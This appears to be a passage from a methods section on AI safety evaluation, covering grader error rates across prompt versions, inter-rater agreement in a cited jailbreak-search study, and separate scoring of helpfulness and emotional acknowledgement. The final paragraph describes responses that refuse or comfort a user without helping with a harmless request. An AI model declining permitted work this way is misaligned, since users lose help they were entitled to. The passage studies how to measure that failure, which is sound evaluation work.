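Evaluators must check the grader's error rates separately for each version. A grader might be more lenient towards a response that begins with sympathy, or mistake the sympathy for a refusal. Either error would create a false difference between versions. Hiding the opening sentence from the grader would help, but a response that mentions the user's shaking hands would still reveal it.

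Agreement between a grader and people is often only moderate. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) used invented user backgrounds to search for jailbreaks, and its grader's agreement with one human rater was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a single rater, it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement was due to grader error. At least two people should therefore independently grade each response in the human-checked sample.

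Safety evaluations should score each response separately on whether it gave the user what they asked for (fully, partly or not at all) and whether it acknowledged how the user felt. Separate scores would distinguish a kind refusal from a kind answer, and would identify responses that comfort a distressed person without helping with a harmless request.
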